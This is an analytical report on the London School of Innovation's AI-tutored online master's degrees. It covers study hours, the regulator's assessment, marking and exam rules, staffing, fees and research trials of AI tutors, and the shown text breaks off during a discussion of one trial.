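Those 81 hours include summative assessment, which in this module is an individual essay and an invigilated exam, each worth half the mark. LSI's module pages also set out time for self-study, tutor-led study, AI-led learning and group learning, but the assessors don't report how many hours each one gets. They considered the allocation appropriate for a master's degree because students at that level do more independent work. They don't explain the 69-hour difference between the example and the notional total.

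The module may still be large enough despite the gap, because notional hours are only an estimate and LSI awards credit when students show that they have achieved the learning outcomes, however long they took. LSI also says on its master's page that it measures progress by understanding, not time spent. An adaptive tutor should also let some students finish sooner than others.

But the missing detail makes the degree hard to compare with others. A module with 20 hours of seminars and one with two could both be listed at 81 hours. LSI already records times for each type of activity, so it should be able to supply the full breakdown and explain how the hours in the example add up to 150. The tutor-led figure would be the most useful, because it would show how much teaching a student can expect from people.

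### Does more engagement mean better teaching?

LSI argues that its method improves quality by making students more engaged. A lecturer with fifty students, it says, has to choose one pace and one set of examples, and a student who gets lost may wait days for help. An AI tutor can explain the point again immediately, use an example from the student's own work and set another exercise. Khamooshi argues that students will therefore practise more and ask more questions, while academics spend less time repeating lectures and more time with individual students.

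Khamooshi told Future Campus that "poor pedagogy with AI is still poor pedagogy, only faster". He attributes the benefit of AI teaching to continuous explanation, practice and questioning, and says it took considerable design and engineering to make AI provide them.

The Office for Students assessors agreed with much of this. They described LSI's teaching systems as innovative and consistent with good practice, and they expected weekly exercises with prompt feedback to help students develop.

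The argument is strongest against courses taught mainly through lectures. Many online master's degrees already use short videos, quizzes, forums and live seminars, so LSI's tutor needs to improve on those as well. The claim that students get more contact with academics also depends on how many LSI employs and how they use the time that AI saves.

Engagement is easier to measure than learning. LSI's platform can record that a student opened ten chapters and answered 200 questions, but the student may have relied on the AI tutor's hints throughout. The essay and the invigilated exam are better evidence of learning, because academics mark them and students can't use the tutor in the exam. Trials of AI tutors elsewhere can help show whether extra practice improves results, but not whether LSI's software does.

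### The warning about distance students

The Office for Students assessors were less comfortable with how much distance students would depend on AI. LSI's note on AI in teaching described AI support alongside set periods when staff would be available. The assessors called this approach innovative and potentially effective, but also "non-standard", and warned that relying on it too heavily may add risk (paragraph 284). They therefore wanted LSI to set out in its New DAPs plan how it would monitor and manage AI in teaching and assessment.

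The assessors don't list the risks they had in mind. An obvious one is that a weakness in the model could affect every student on a module, whereas a weak seminar tutor affects one group. Another is that a student could work for months without a person noticing a misunderstanding. LSI's dashboards may help with the second problem, but they depend partly on the AI's assessment of what the student has mastered. A module leader who regularly read a sample of students' conversations with the AI tutor would provide a more independent check.

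Group work is another concern, because hybrid students will be able to work together after seminars, while online students will have simulated interaction with avatars. All students can use the discussion forums, where AI avatars will also take part. The assessors accepted that LSI could not reproduce group work exactly for both modes, but asked for monitoring to make sure that online students have a fair experience. A simulated colleague can give useful practice in arguing a case, but a course in project management or leadership should also teach students to deal with real colleagues, who, unlike avatars, may miss a deadline because a child is sick or become professional contacts after the course.

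The assessors also worried that students could misuse discussion forums in which AI agents hold "synthetic discussion". LSI reassured them that it would deal with this through induction, training in academic skills and its academic misconduct policy. Those measures address students' behaviour but don't cover how many posts should come from AI, or whether students can easily tell which ones do. With a small first intake, a few active agents could make a forum look busy when hardly any students are using it.

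LSI plans some real contact between online students through a Social Integration module in its induction, where they meet staff and one another in online breakout rooms. The assessors saw the module and considered it good practice. LSI will record it for students who can't attend, although watching a recording is a poor substitute for taking part.

### When will in-person teaching start?

Sources differ on when students will be able to attend in person. According to Times Higher Education, LSI will introduce blended learning in its second year of operation. The Office for Students assessors say LSI will start with distance learning only and add a hybrid option, with in-person attendance, in Year Three.

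Year Three and the second year of operation could refer to roughly the same period. Year Three would begin in the second quarter of 2027 if counted from the plan's original start in the second quarter of 2025. When Kathrani spoke, LSI still expected to open in June 2026, so its second year of operation would begin in June 2027. If LSI now counts from the beginning of its probation, Year Three starts in March 2028. A second year counted from a February 2027 intake would start at almost the same time.

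The London School of Innovation (LSI) has given conflicting information about whether its master's degrees are fully online. In April 2026, it listed all six as "100% online" but offered three kinds of blended study in the questions and answers on the same page. In its August fact sheet, it said that all courses were online. A full-time student starting in February 2027 should therefore expect to complete most or all of the degree online, unless LSI confirms otherwise in writing.

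The delay may also prevent a comparison of online and hybrid students' experience until the second half of the probation. The assessors want that experience monitored once LSI has both groups.

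## Who marks the work

LSI limits its AI tutor to formative (practice) work. Academics mark summative work, which counts towards the degree. In a taught module, this is typically an exam and a piece of coursework. Under LSI's *Assessment Regulations*, students can also get comments on formative work from staff and classmates.

The AI's feedback can still affect a student's result, because students use it to decide what to revise. If the AI praises a student's weak arguments every week, the student may not learn of the problem until an academic fails the essay. The Office for Students assessors didn't compare the AI's comments with an academic's. LSI could do so by asking academics to assess a sample of practice work without seeing the AI's comments, then checking how often they disagreed with the AI and whether it was too generous or too harsh. Being too generous is probably worse, since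 a student who is praised has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

LSI has said more clearly in public than in its rules that people do the summative marking. Its *Marking, Grading, and External Scrutiny Regulations* tell markers to use academic judgement and only the materials that the module leader provides, but don't mention AI. A marker could reasonably wonder whether drafting comments with a chatbot is allowed. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* requires staff to disclose any use of AI and to fill in a form before introducing "AI-driven assessments", but these requirements are not a ban. An approver could ask LSI to add a sentence to the marking rules saying whether markers may use AI to decide marks or draft comments.

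### The chatbot objection

Academics mark the summative work that decides who gets an LSI degree, according to Times Higher Education. A blog post called *A Chatbot Masters?*, which mocked the degrees as "taught and assessed by AI", quotes the article's passage on assignments but omits the word "Formative" just before the quoted text and the clause about academics marking summative work just after it. Ellipses mark both cuts, but anyone who read only the post would think that AI decides who gets the degree.

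The post's main joke still works after the correction. The blogger argues that if chatbots can deliver and assess a qualification, they can also do the job it prepares people for. This doesn't follow from the teaching alone, because a video can teach someone to repair a boiler without being able to repair one. Assessment is closer to the job, since software that can reliably tell a good data analysis from a bad one can probably produce a good one too. LSI leaves that judgement to academics when the mark counts, but it trusts AI with a version of it every week, so it is assuming that AI can already do some of what its students are learning.

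Khamooshi, answering for LSI, told Future Campus that students will use AI in their careers, so assessment should test whether they can use it "intelligently, critically and responsibly". Khamooshi's main concern is whether people understand a subject well enough to question the AI's output, improve it and take responsibility for the result. Kathrani similarly describes a partnership between people and AI.

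This is a reasonable answer, since somebody has to decide whether to act on a model's prediction and deal with the consequences. But it is also a forecast about the job market, and LSI has no graduates to test it against. It also sets LSI a demanding standard, because if judgement is what a graduate has to offer, a student who can only get a chatbot to write a plausible essay should not pass.

The blogger ends by saying sarcastically that the degrees must be fine because the regulator approved them. This doubt about relying on the approval is fair when it comes to marking. The assessors thought LSI's sample briefs and exam papers suited a master's degree, but they had no marked work to judge.

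### From the brief to the examination board

Suppose 40 students take a 15-credit module with an essay and an exam, each worth half the mark. The module leader writes the essay brief, the marking criteria and guidance for markers. A panel of LSI academics checks that the task tests what the module teaches, at the right level, since careful marking can't make up for a question that tests the wrong thing. The module leader then revises the brief and sends it to the external examiner, an academic from another institution. The Director of Education must approve the whole process before LSI can use the brief.

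Students submit the essay through the AGS with an ID number instead of a name, and sign a declaration that the work is their own. An essay up to 24 hours late loses 10 per cent, although the penalty can't turn a pass into a fail. An essay more than 24 hours late gets zero, unless LSI accepts the student's reasons.

The module leader meets the markers to agree how to apply the criteria, which cover knowledge and understanding, intellectual skills, technical or practical skills, and professional or transferable skills. LSI has general criteria for Level 7, and each module leader adapts them to the task. The Office for Students assessors warned that the general criteria, the adapted criteria and the module's learning outcomes could become inconsistent. For example, the learning outcomes might include building models, while the criteria give most of the marks for clear writing. LSI told the assessors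 that course teams would start from the general criteria, but the assessors still wanted someone to check real assessments during probation.

A second academic then moderates a quarter of the essays, including every fail and every essay within two marks of a grade boundary. If this moderator disagrees with the marking, LSI appoints another moderator. If they still can't agree, a different marker re-marks the essays.

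The final project gets more attention, as two academics independently mark every part of it. Students write a report of about 10,000 words, give a recorded 20-minute presentation and submit an "artefact", which could be a prototype, an analytical tool or a business plan. The project is worth 60 of the degree's 180 credits.

After moderation, the external examiner reviews a sample of the essays. The module leader discusses the draft marks with programme leaders, gets the Director of Education's approval and sends them to the Module Examination Board at least three working days before it meets. That board confirms the marks, and a Programme Examination Board later uses them to decide who receives a degree and with what classification.

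Students should get their feedback within 20 working days of the deadline. They may therefore see a mark before the board has confirmed it, and LSI requires staff to tell them that it is provisional. The target for feedback returned on time is at least 95 per cent in LSI's marking regulations but 90 per cent in its assessment regulations.

Some of LSI's other targets could work against strict marking. The school wants an average pass mark of at least 55 per cent on postgraduate modules, fewer than 20 per cent of students needing to retake or resubmit work, and positive feedback from external examiners at least 90 per cent of the time. Tracking these figures is useful because a sudden change could be a sign of bad teaching or a badly written exam. But the easiest way to hit the first two targets is to mark generously. External examiners are the main protection against this, so a target for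 positive feedback from them is unhelpful.

### Ten scripts out of forty

In the example, the external examiner sees ten essays, a quarter of the 40 students' work. If LSI samples each assessment separately, the examiner also sees ten exam scripts. The module leader adds the brief, the criteria, details of the moderation and a list of all the marks, so the examiner can check whether the sample looks typical.

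The Office for Students assessors found a flat 25 per cent sample unusual. In their experience, other UK institutions set a minimum sample size and make sure the sample covers the full range of grades. They accepted LSI's rule as suitable for the number of students the school plans to teach, because the sample should give the examiner enough work to judge the marking. They said the rule may need review as the school grows. LSI's current regulations specify scripts from all grades, which partly addresses the concern.

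They still set no minimum, and a minimum would help most in a very small module. With eight students, a quarter is two scripts, which can't show much about how a marker uses the scale. This could easily happen, because LSI expects a modest first intake. It would be simple to send the examiner every script from modules with fewer than, say, twenty students.

The external sample may also be too small for what it has to include. LSI's marking regulations describe it as 25 per cent, "including all fails and borderline cases". Grade boundaries for a UK master's degree are usually 50, 60 and 70, so marks of 48 to 52, 58 to 62 and 68 to 72 would be borderline. If the 40 marks were spread evenly from 45 to 74, about 20 would be borderline and another four would be clear fails. The examiner would need 24 scripts, but 25 per cent is only ten, and even the 24 would leave out many secure passes. The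 rule makes more sense if 25 per cent is the minimum, and LSI should say whether it is.

### Who has the last word?

External examiners advise on standards but don't settle disputes between LSI's own markers. The assessors found the role consistent with normal practice in UK higher education. Under LSI's *External Examiner Regulations*, examiners normally serve for four years and can't be current staff, governors, or anyone who worked or studied there in the previous five years. They also can't have a close professional or personal relationship with the course's staff or students. LSI should include the examiners' names and institutions in its module or programme information, so an approver can check their expertise and independence.

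LSI's Academic Board approved the first examiners in February 2025. If their four-year terms began then and teaching starts in February 2027, their terms will be half over before they see any student's work.

Examiners have some power. An examination board can't make valid decisions unless at least one of them attends. At the end of each meeting, LSI asks them to sign a statement that the board followed its procedures, and an examiner who refuses must explain why in writing.

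The weak point is that the explanation goes to the chair of the Academic Board. When the assessors visited, the chair was the Director of Education, and the assessors warned about how many roles that person held. The director also makes the final decision if a module leader and an external examiner can't agree, and the chair receives the examiner's separate report on standards. An examiner who thinks the director is protecting weak marking would therefore have to complain to the director.

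LSI has one way around this, a whistleblowing policy that lets external examiners go directly to a member of the Board of Governors. But whistleblowing is a drastic step for an ordinary disagreement over whether an essay deserves 58 or 62. It would be better for one of the Academic Board's external members to receive these reports and settle disputes.

### Exams without AI

The exam is LSI's main evidence that a student can do the work alone. It lasts an hour and a half for a 15-credit module and two hours for a 30-credit module. Students take it online without notes, websites or AI, and no member of staff can make an exception to the AI ban. LSI checks their identity with a two-step login and a live camera feed. It also plans to use a lockdown browser, which stops students from opening other programs. Students without a suitable room or computer can take the exam at the school if they give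 a week's notice.

This seems stricter than the system the assessors considered. They mentioned open-book exams among LSI's formats, but LSI now says all its exams are closed-book. The most detailed camera rules in the current regulations are still in a section headed "Procedures for Open-Book Examination". Students must be alone and stay in view. Their device photographs or films the room every few seconds, using either front and back cameras or one camera and a large mirror. LSI presumably means these rules to cover closed-book exams too, but a student accused of breaking them could argue that they don't apply.

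The Office for Students assessors thought that LSI's proctoring software, which supervises exams remotely, would probably be effective. They based this on a discussion of a hypothetical student who used AI in an exam and on LSI's explanation that the software could detect it, but they don't describe a trial. A lockdown browser can control only the computer it runs on, so it is harder to detect cheating that involves a second phone, an earpiece or a person just out of view. LSI could test its system with a mock exam in which some volunteers try to cheat, and count how many it catches.

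It should also count how many honest students the software flags. If 200 students take an exam and ten cheat, software that catches eight of the ten but also flags one honest student in twenty will produce about 18 flags, more than half of them false. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the recording, not proof of cheating.

The exam alone can't ensure that students earn the degree through their own work. A student who gets 70 for the essay and 30 for the exam has an average of 50, which is usually enough to pass at master's level. LSI's assessment regulations don't say whether students have to pass each half separately. If they don't, someone could pass a module after showing very little knowledge under supervision. An approver should ask LSI about this, and ask it to compare each student's two marks. A large gap has many innocent explanations, such as exam nerves, but many large gaps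 in the same module would suggest that the coursework isn't measuring the students' own ability.

### Coursework that requires AI

LSI requires students to use AI in coursework, whereas many universities have tried to keep it out. The module leader must assign each piece of coursework to one of two classes, depending on what the module is supposed to teach, and consult the Director of Education.

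| Class | Where it applies | What students do | What they submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Prohibited | All exams | Answer from their own knowledge | Exam answers |
| AI Assistive | Coursework | Use AI for set supporting tasks, such as challenging their assumptions | Their own work, with the evidence of AI use that the brief requests |
| AI Integral | Coursework | Direct AI tools, then test, criticise and refine the results | The work, with important prompts, outputs and criticisms where relevant |

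The final project must also involve AI, in either the assistive or the integral way, although not necessarily in every part.

This makes the brief much harder to write. It has to list the permitted tools, the activities students must do with AI and the uses that are prohibited. It also has to state how students should disclose their use of AI and what evidence they should keep. Finally, it has to distinguish the help AI may give from the knowledge and judgement students must show on their own, and the marking criteria have to reflect that distinction.

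In a brief for the hospital example in the previous section, students might direct an AI coding tool to build a model that predicts missed appointments. The data could contain a trap, such as a column that staff fill in only after the patient fails to arrive. A model that uses this column will look very accurate in testing but be useless to the hospital, because the information won't exist when the prediction is needed. Students would submit their prompts, explain what was wrong with the first model and justify their changes. The criteria should give most of the credit for finding the flaw and little for tidy code, which the AI can supply.

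In LSI's technical coursework, the solution is worth 60 per cent of the mark. The other 40 per cent is for a report of up to 1,500 words in which students evaluate their solution. This format suits a task that AI can largely complete, though the approver may want the weights reversed. LSI's fact sheet left unclear whether role-play could count towards the degree, but LSI lists simulation and role-play among its approved types of coursework, so it can, and academics mark it.

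Students can also use AI to fake the judgement. A chatbot can find the suspicious column, write a thoughtful criticism of its own first attempt and produce a convincing history of prompts. LSI bans AI in exams, so it tests how students use AI through coursework, which is unsupervised. As a result, the skill Khamooshi values most is checked less reliably than students' knowledge. LSI could improve this by asking some students to explain their coursework in a short conversation with the marker. Markers could also ask questions at the project presentation, but the assessment regulations describe a 20-minute talk and don't mention questions.

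Even accurate AI-detection software would be of little use to LSI when students had to use AI for an essay. Markers need to know whether students went beyond the permitted help and whether they disclosed their use of AI honestly. LSI runs plagiarism and similarity checks on written work, but these can't establish either. Markers will have to rely on the evidence students submit and on their own judgement of whether it is consistent.

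### Suspected cheating and appeals

Using AI in a forbidden way, or failing to disclose its use, is misconduct under LSI's *Academic Misconduct Regulations*. A marker or external examiner who suspects it tells the module leader, who investigates or appoints someone else to investigate. Students who didn't understand the rules can receive guidance and a warning. More serious cases go to a panel, where students can see the evidence, bring a companion and reply before the panel decides. Penalties range from a formal warning to expulsion.

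People decide misconduct cases at every stage. This fits a warning from Kathrani, who told Future Campus that suspected misconduct is among the areas where automation is riskiest because it affects people's life chances. However, the module leader normally chairs the panel, and LSI doesn't exclude one who has already investigated the case. LSI bars whoever reported the student from being one of the panel's two other academics, but not from chairing it. It could fix both problems by always using a chair from another module.

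Students can't appeal solely because they think an essay deserved a higher mark, since LSI treats academic judgement as final. An appeal against an examination board's decision goes to the student success team, and the chair or another member of the Academic Board investigates. LSI should always assign another member, because the chair may also have led the examination board. Students appeal misconduct findings in writing to the Director of Education, and a separate panel hears valid appeals. Students who are still dissatisfied can complain to an independent adjudicator.

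The assessors noted that LSI had based its procedures on national guidance, which suggests completing an appeal within 90 calendar days. LSI keeps its exam recordings for three months. A student could take an exam in June, learn of a misconduct finding in July and still be appealing in September, when the recording that might prove or disprove the case is due for deletion. LSI needs a rule that keeps the recording until the case is over.

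## Staff, student numbers and fees

LSI's academics lead modules, check AI-written material, mark students' work, supervise final projects and act as personal tutors, while the AI tutor does most of the explaining. LSI plans to have about as many teachers per student as other London providers of similar courses. When the assessors visited in 2025, it had recruited five teachers, all adjuncts working part-time on contract.

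### A lecturer's job without lectures

LSI also expects its academics to improve modules by studying data on students' progress. Personal tutors refer serious problems to specialist staff.

Kathrani, a former law lecturer at the University of Westminster, told Times Higher Education that the time AI saves could go to research as well as to one-to-one teaching, although hours used for one are not available for the other. LSI's software includes a workload model that allocates duties such as module leadership and personal tutoring, so the school should be able to say how many hours a full-time academic gets for research and for one-to-one teaching. It told the assessors that it allows 40 hours a year for professional development, roughly one working week.

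LSI has changed its plans for who would teach. In 2024 it told assessors for the Office for Students that visiting lecturers who worked in the industry would do much of the teaching, alongside "virtual mentors". By 2025 it planned to start with adjuncts and then move mainly to full-time staff.

### The first five teachers

The CVs of the five adjuncts showed a mix of industry and academic experience. The Office for Students assessors found "some, but limited" evidence that the adjuncts had the subject expertise for LSI's courses, and similarly limited experience of flipped learning. Elsewhere in the same report, however, the assessors say the CVs already show expertise in the areas LSI will teach, but add that some of this experience, such as designing training and working on large transformation projects, isn't directly relevant to the academic posts. The cautious finding is safer to rely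 on, because LSI acknowledged the gap in its own plans.

A small intake doesn't make the gap easier to fill. Studyportals' course listing, *MSc AI for Business Transformation (Online)*, shows ten taught modules for that degree alone, from Applied Machine Learning to Interaction Design for User-Centred Systems. In 2024 LSI planned a first intake of 30 students. At 18 students per teacher, they would need fewer than two full-time teachers, and two people are unlikely to be experts in all ten subjects. During the first year, an approver will learn more from a list of module leaders and their qualifications than from the student-staff ratio.

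According to the assessors, the job descriptions for full-time academics set out the expertise needed for four master's courses, but not for the two most technical ones, the MSc AI and Machine Learning and the MSc Software Technical Leadership. The general description asks for expertise in four of ten areas, which range from AI and data science to project management and leadership, so someone might meet it without being able to teach deep learning.

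LSI gives candidates for associate and assistant professor posts a 60-minute test in addition to an interview. They plan a flipped class from material that LSI supplies, and explain how they would assess students, give feedback and collect students' views. Candidates for full professor do not take the test. Professors and associate professors need a doctorate, while assistant professors need only a master's degree, the same level as the courses they will teach.

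New staff take a module called Science of Adult Education, which introduces LSI's teaching method. LSI plans to add mentoring in the second year. Staff can also observe one another's teaching, but this is voluntary. LSI could make it compulsory in a teacher's first year, since the first recruits had little experience of the method.

### Growing from 15 staff to 43

LSI told the Office for Students assessors that it would have 15 staff in its first year of teaching, 32 in the second and 43 in the third. These totals cover education, student services, operations and technology. Over the same period, LSI expected to go from no students to 350 across all its courses. The assessors thought the growth in staff matched the growth in students.

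LSI's student target was already ambitious in 2024. It planned to admit 100 students in its first year, in groups of 30, 30 and 40, followed by 50 in October 2026 and 110 in February 2027. The launch has since been delayed, so the intake figures and the years in the staffing plan no longer match the current calendar.

LSI expected to recruit full-time module leaders by June 2027, but it set that date when it still planned to open in October 2025. If the date hasn't changed, students who start in February 2027 will have adjunct module leaders for their first semester. If recruitment has been delayed as long as the launch, a full-time student could finish the degree before the full-time module leaders arrive.

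The assessors warned that the London School of Innovation's (LSI's) plans for recruiting staff "may be overly ambitious", because staff need specific expertise and must also work productively with AI. LSI says in its FAQs that it gives priority to candidates with doctorates, teaching qualifications and recent publications in both their own subject and teaching, which narrows the field further. People who meet all these criteria and understand current AI can usually find work at a larger university or a technology company. The assessors still judged the plans credible and saw no evidence that LSI couldn't carry them out.

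LSI also has to recruit staff, mainly programme leaders, to reduce its heavy reliance on its Director of Education. The assessors say in one passage that it had already recruited programme leaders, but in several others they describe this as a task for the first year. An approver should ask for the programme leaders' names and start dates.

### What 18 students per teacher can buy

At 18 students per teacher, LSI would need about 19 full-time teachers for 350 students, leaving 24 of its 43 staff in other jobs. Khamooshi says the school also uses more than 150 specialised AI agents for work such as admissions, student support and compliance, but even a small school still needs people to run its finances, support students in a crisis and keep the software working.

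LSI chose the ratio by looking at London providers with similar courses. If it sticks to the plan, AI will replace its lectures, but it will have at least as many teachers per student as its competitors. This is the best evidence for LSI's claim that it wants to use academics differently rather than do without them. However, LSI does not yet have the 350 students or 19 teachers it plans for.

The number of teachers LSI needs to meet the ratio also depends on how it counts students and staff. Universities often count a half-time student as half a student and a half-time teacher as half a teacher. If all 350 students were part-time and each counted as half, LSI could meet the ratio with about ten full-time teachers. The ratio would mean less if LSI counted every adjunct as a whole teacher, or included directors who teach only occasionally.

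A rough estimate of the work involved shows what the ratio could allow. It assumes a full-time student who takes eight 15-credit modules, each with one exam and one piece of coursework, and then a final project. The times are illustrative and don't come from LSI.

| Task | Assumption | Academic hours per student |
|---|---|---|
| Marking exams and coursework | 16 pieces, half an hour each | 8 |
| Moderation | A quarter of the pieces, half an hour each | 2 |
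| Marking the final project | Two academics, three hours each | 6 |
| Supervising the final project | Ten hours | 10 |
| Personal tutoring | Three half-hour meetings | 1.5 |
| Total | | 27.5 |

For 18 students this comes to 495 hours, out of a working year of about 1,600. Each teacher would have about 1,100 hours left for seminars, individual help, checking AI-written material, updating modules, research and administration. If a teacher spent 360 of those hours on individual meetings, each student would get 20 hours a year on top of the tutoring and supervision in the table.

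The London School of Innovation could therefore afford to promise much more contact than the three tutor meetings a year it described to the assessors. It already advertises "frequent one-to-one sessions" in place of lectures. If it guaranteed a minimum number of hours, applicants would know what "frequent" means, and an approver could see that the time AI saves goes to students.

### Two prices for the same degree

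LSI has published two different fees for its master's degrees. LSI's *Funding Your Master's Studies* gives £9,900 for the 2026/27 academic year, and the school's August 2026 fact sheet has the same figure. But in April Khamooshi wrote that the fee was typically £11,900, and in June LSI's *Tuition Fees* used that figure in an example of how a graduate might repay a loan. Studyportals also lists £11,900.

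The higher figure may not be out of date. In late October the London School of Innovation advertised the MSc AI for Business Transformation at £496 a month, which comes to £11,904 over the 24 months of the part-time course. But Khamooshi says scholarships can cut the cost to £4,950, exactly half of £9,900. The school may have changed its price more than once, or the lower figure may include a discount that the school's pages don't explain.

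Applicants should rely on the total in their offer letter, because accepting the offer creates a contract to pay it. London School of Innovation's *Tuition Fees, Additional Charges, and Deposits Policy and Schedule* sets a target of 100 per cent accuracy for published fees, but the school is not currently meeting it. Under the same policy, fees generally rise every August by 5 per cent or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher. Part-time students should check whether the increase will apply to their second year. Students who have to repeat a 15-credit module pay a twelfth of the course fee again, which is £825 or £992 depending on which published course fee is correct, but retaking only the assessment is free.

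The fee covers the learning materials, the AI tutor, supervision, assessment and student support, but not a computer or any outside certificates. According to the London School of Innovation, eligible UK students can borrow up to £12,858 through the government's Master's Loan, which could cover either price.

Walbrook Institute London's *MSc Business and Management with Artificial Intelligence*, a degree in a similar subject, costs UK students £10,500 and international students £16,500. A UK student would pay £600 less at LSI at its lower fee of £9,900, or £1,400 more at its higher fee of £11,900. An international student would save £6,600 or £4,600 before any scholarship, since LSI says it charges everyone the same.

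Walbrook's 18-month course is taught on campus, so its fees also cover classrooms and face-to-face teaching. Another online degree would be a closer comparison. An applicant comparing LSI with another online school could ask both for the total fee and the guaranteed hours with an academic, since a degree that costs £2,000 more could be better value if it includes a weekly seminar.

### Would the fees pay for 43 people?

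The table shows LSI's estimated yearly fee income with 350 students, before scholarships and discounts, assuming part-time students pay half the course fee each year.

| Mix of students | At £9,900 | At £11,900 |
|---|---|---|
| All full-time | £3.5 million | £4.2 million |
| Half full-time, half part-time | £2.6 million | £3.1 million |
| All part-time | £1.7 million | £2.1 million |

LSI aims its courses at people in the middle of their careers, so many students may choose to study part-time. If half do, the school would take in about £60,000 a year for each of its 43 staff at the lower fee. That money has to pay for salaries, pensions, marketing, premises and the AI tutor's computing power, which looks tight for a school that wants to hire people with doctorates and AI skills in London. With only full-time students, it would take in a more comfortable £81,000 per member of staff.

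Scholarships would reduce the total. The London School of Innovation (LSI) offers each cohort 20 need-based awards of £3,000. If LSI awarded them all to three cohorts a year, they would cost £180,000 a year. Other scholarships, including whichever one cuts the fee to £4,950, would add to that.

If LSI recruits fewer students than planned, it could hire teachers more slowly, since part-time students need less teaching each year. It also earns money from short courses, and its founders have financed it so far. But cutting teaching posts will still be among the most tempting ways to save money. Moving from 18 students per teacher to 36 would reduce the number of full-time teachers from about 19 to ten, and with the AI tutor the courses could continue much as before. The order that gives LSI its powers doesn't set a ratio, so an approver should ask for the current figure every year.

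### Does AI teaching threaten academics' jobs?

LSI told Future Campus that it did not adopt AI tutors to save money. However, its *International Student Fees* says that the AI platform reduces overheads, which allows the school to charge home and international students the same. Both statements can be true, because savings may be a welcome result of the design without being the reason for it, and a school can spend less on administration without employing fewer teachers. LSI's student-staff ratio is easier to check than its motives, and so far the planned ratio supports its account.

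Future Campus quotes Khamooshi as writing that AI is "unbundling" the academic's role, which has combined teacher, examiner and authority on a subject. In *If AI becomes the primary tutor, what is the academic actually for*, Khamooshi (2026) argues that explaining things takes up most of a lecturer's timetable, and that AI can now do much of it, at any hour and at each student's pace. He concludes that academics are no longer valuable mainly for what they know or when they are available. He sees their remaining role as judging whether a student has reasoned well about a problem with no clear answer, such as the ethics of facial recognition in public healthcare. He calls this "intellectual arbitration" and thinks it may be harder than lecturing.

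He thinks academics could become either quality controllers, who concentrate on marking, research supervision and difficult cases, or architects, who design the exercises and standards that AI tutors use. LSI plans for its staff to do both. Its recruitment test suits the architect role better, because candidates plan a class and its assessment, but the assessors don't mention them judging any student work. Asking candidates to mark two or three sample essays would test the skill that Khamooshi considers most valuable.

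One objection is that explaining a subject and judging students' work are hard to separate. A lecturer who has explained overfitting to a hundred students knows the usual misunderstandings and can spot them in an essay. An academic who meets students mainly when marking may lose that knowledge or never acquire it. Regular one-to-one sessions between module leaders and students would reduce the problem.

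The other objection is about academics' jobs. In the estimate of academic hours, marking, moderation, supervision and three tutor meetings took 27.5 hours per student. For 350 full-time students that is about 9,600 hours, or the work of six full-time academics. LSI plans to have about 19. The other 13 would do work that a school could reduce or hand to software, including seminars, individual help, module design and research. Khamooshi asks universities whether, if AI could do 60 per cent of an academic's job, they would invest in making the other 40 per cent extraordinary, but a university with a deficit might prefer to employ fewer academics.

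Times Higher Education noted in its article on LSI that many UK academics already fear for their jobs because of universities' financial problems. Kathrani responded that AI could help with workload and that people and AI would work in partnership, which doesn't address the fear of job losses. A lecturer with too much marking and preparation may welcome the help, but software that saves a department a third of its teaching time also makes it easier to cut a third of its posts, and the remaining lecturers could be as busy as before.

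LSI's example can't settle this argument, even if it hires all 19 teachers. It started without any lecturers, so every academic it hires fills a new job. An established university that adopted the same software would have to decide what to do with its existing staff, often while trying to save money.

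## What is known about learning from AI teachers

LSI has published no exam results from its own AI tutor, so an approver has to look at trials of other tutors. Students learned more with AI in some trials, and less or about the same in others. None of the trials followed students through a whole degree taught mainly by software, but the reasons their results differed suggest which parts of LSI's plan need the closest attention.

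### How a trial measures learning

Suppose a university offers an AI tutor to anyone who wants it, and the students who use it get better marks. The tutor may have helped them, or keener students may have been more likely to sign up. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which students get the tutor. If the groups are large enough, they will contain similar proportions of keen and reluctant students, so the tutor is the most likely reason for a difference in results.

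Researchers often randomise whole classes because classmates share a teacher and help one another. Such a trial needs many classes, because one exceptional teacher could skew the result if there were only a few.

Researchers report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare tests with different scales. On an exam with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of students typically score between 50 and 70. A tutor with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would add three marks to the average, enough to move a student in the middle of a group of 100 up about 12 places.

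Most trials compare all the students who had access to an AI tutor, including those who never opened it, with all those who didn't. This is the right comparison for a university deciding whether to buy a tutor. It is less informative about LSI's students, who will have to use theirs.

### Gains at 19 universities, losses at one

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these trials in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, 25 of them for graduate students. Some courses were online or hybrid, and the subjects were close to LSI's, including machine learning, data analytics and decision analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for a particular class, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them immediately and which would wait at least a term.

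Many of the tools resemble parts of LSI's platform. In 19 classes, instructors built personal coaches, some of which used Socratic questions. They built tutors for practice and exam preparation in 18 classes and role-plays in eight. The researchers checked whether exam results had improved more since earlier years in classes with AI than in classes still waiting for it. A marker who was equally strict every year therefore couldn't distort the result.

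Exam results rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed class averages. Either increase is about three marks on the example exam. The likely range for the first estimate is 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Students sat the exams under supervision and without AI.

The same students were no more satisfied with their courses and no more engaged, judging by records such as attendance, homework and time on the course website. LSI argues that its method works by making students more engaged. A school that tracked only activity data would have missed the improvement in these classes, and could also miss a decline.

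The trial has some weaknesses. The instructors volunteered and received workshops and technical help that an ordinary lecturer might not get. The researchers also left out ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the assessments. This was sensible but not planned in advance, and decisions made after a trial begins can affect its result. They also dropped a class from the main analysis because the instructor hadn't had time to make the AI's answers accurate enough to release. That instructor was right to hold the tool back, and LSI should be equally willing to delay a module.

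Liu, Sweet and colleagues found losses instead in a trial of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, 2026). Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI study assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the course materials to answer questions.

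Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29, but this estimate is less certain. Students with access also took part much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

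Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that too few students used the assistant for it to have plausibly caused such large losses. According to Bartanen, only about 15 per cent of those with access ever used it, and around 40 per cent of these had a single session.

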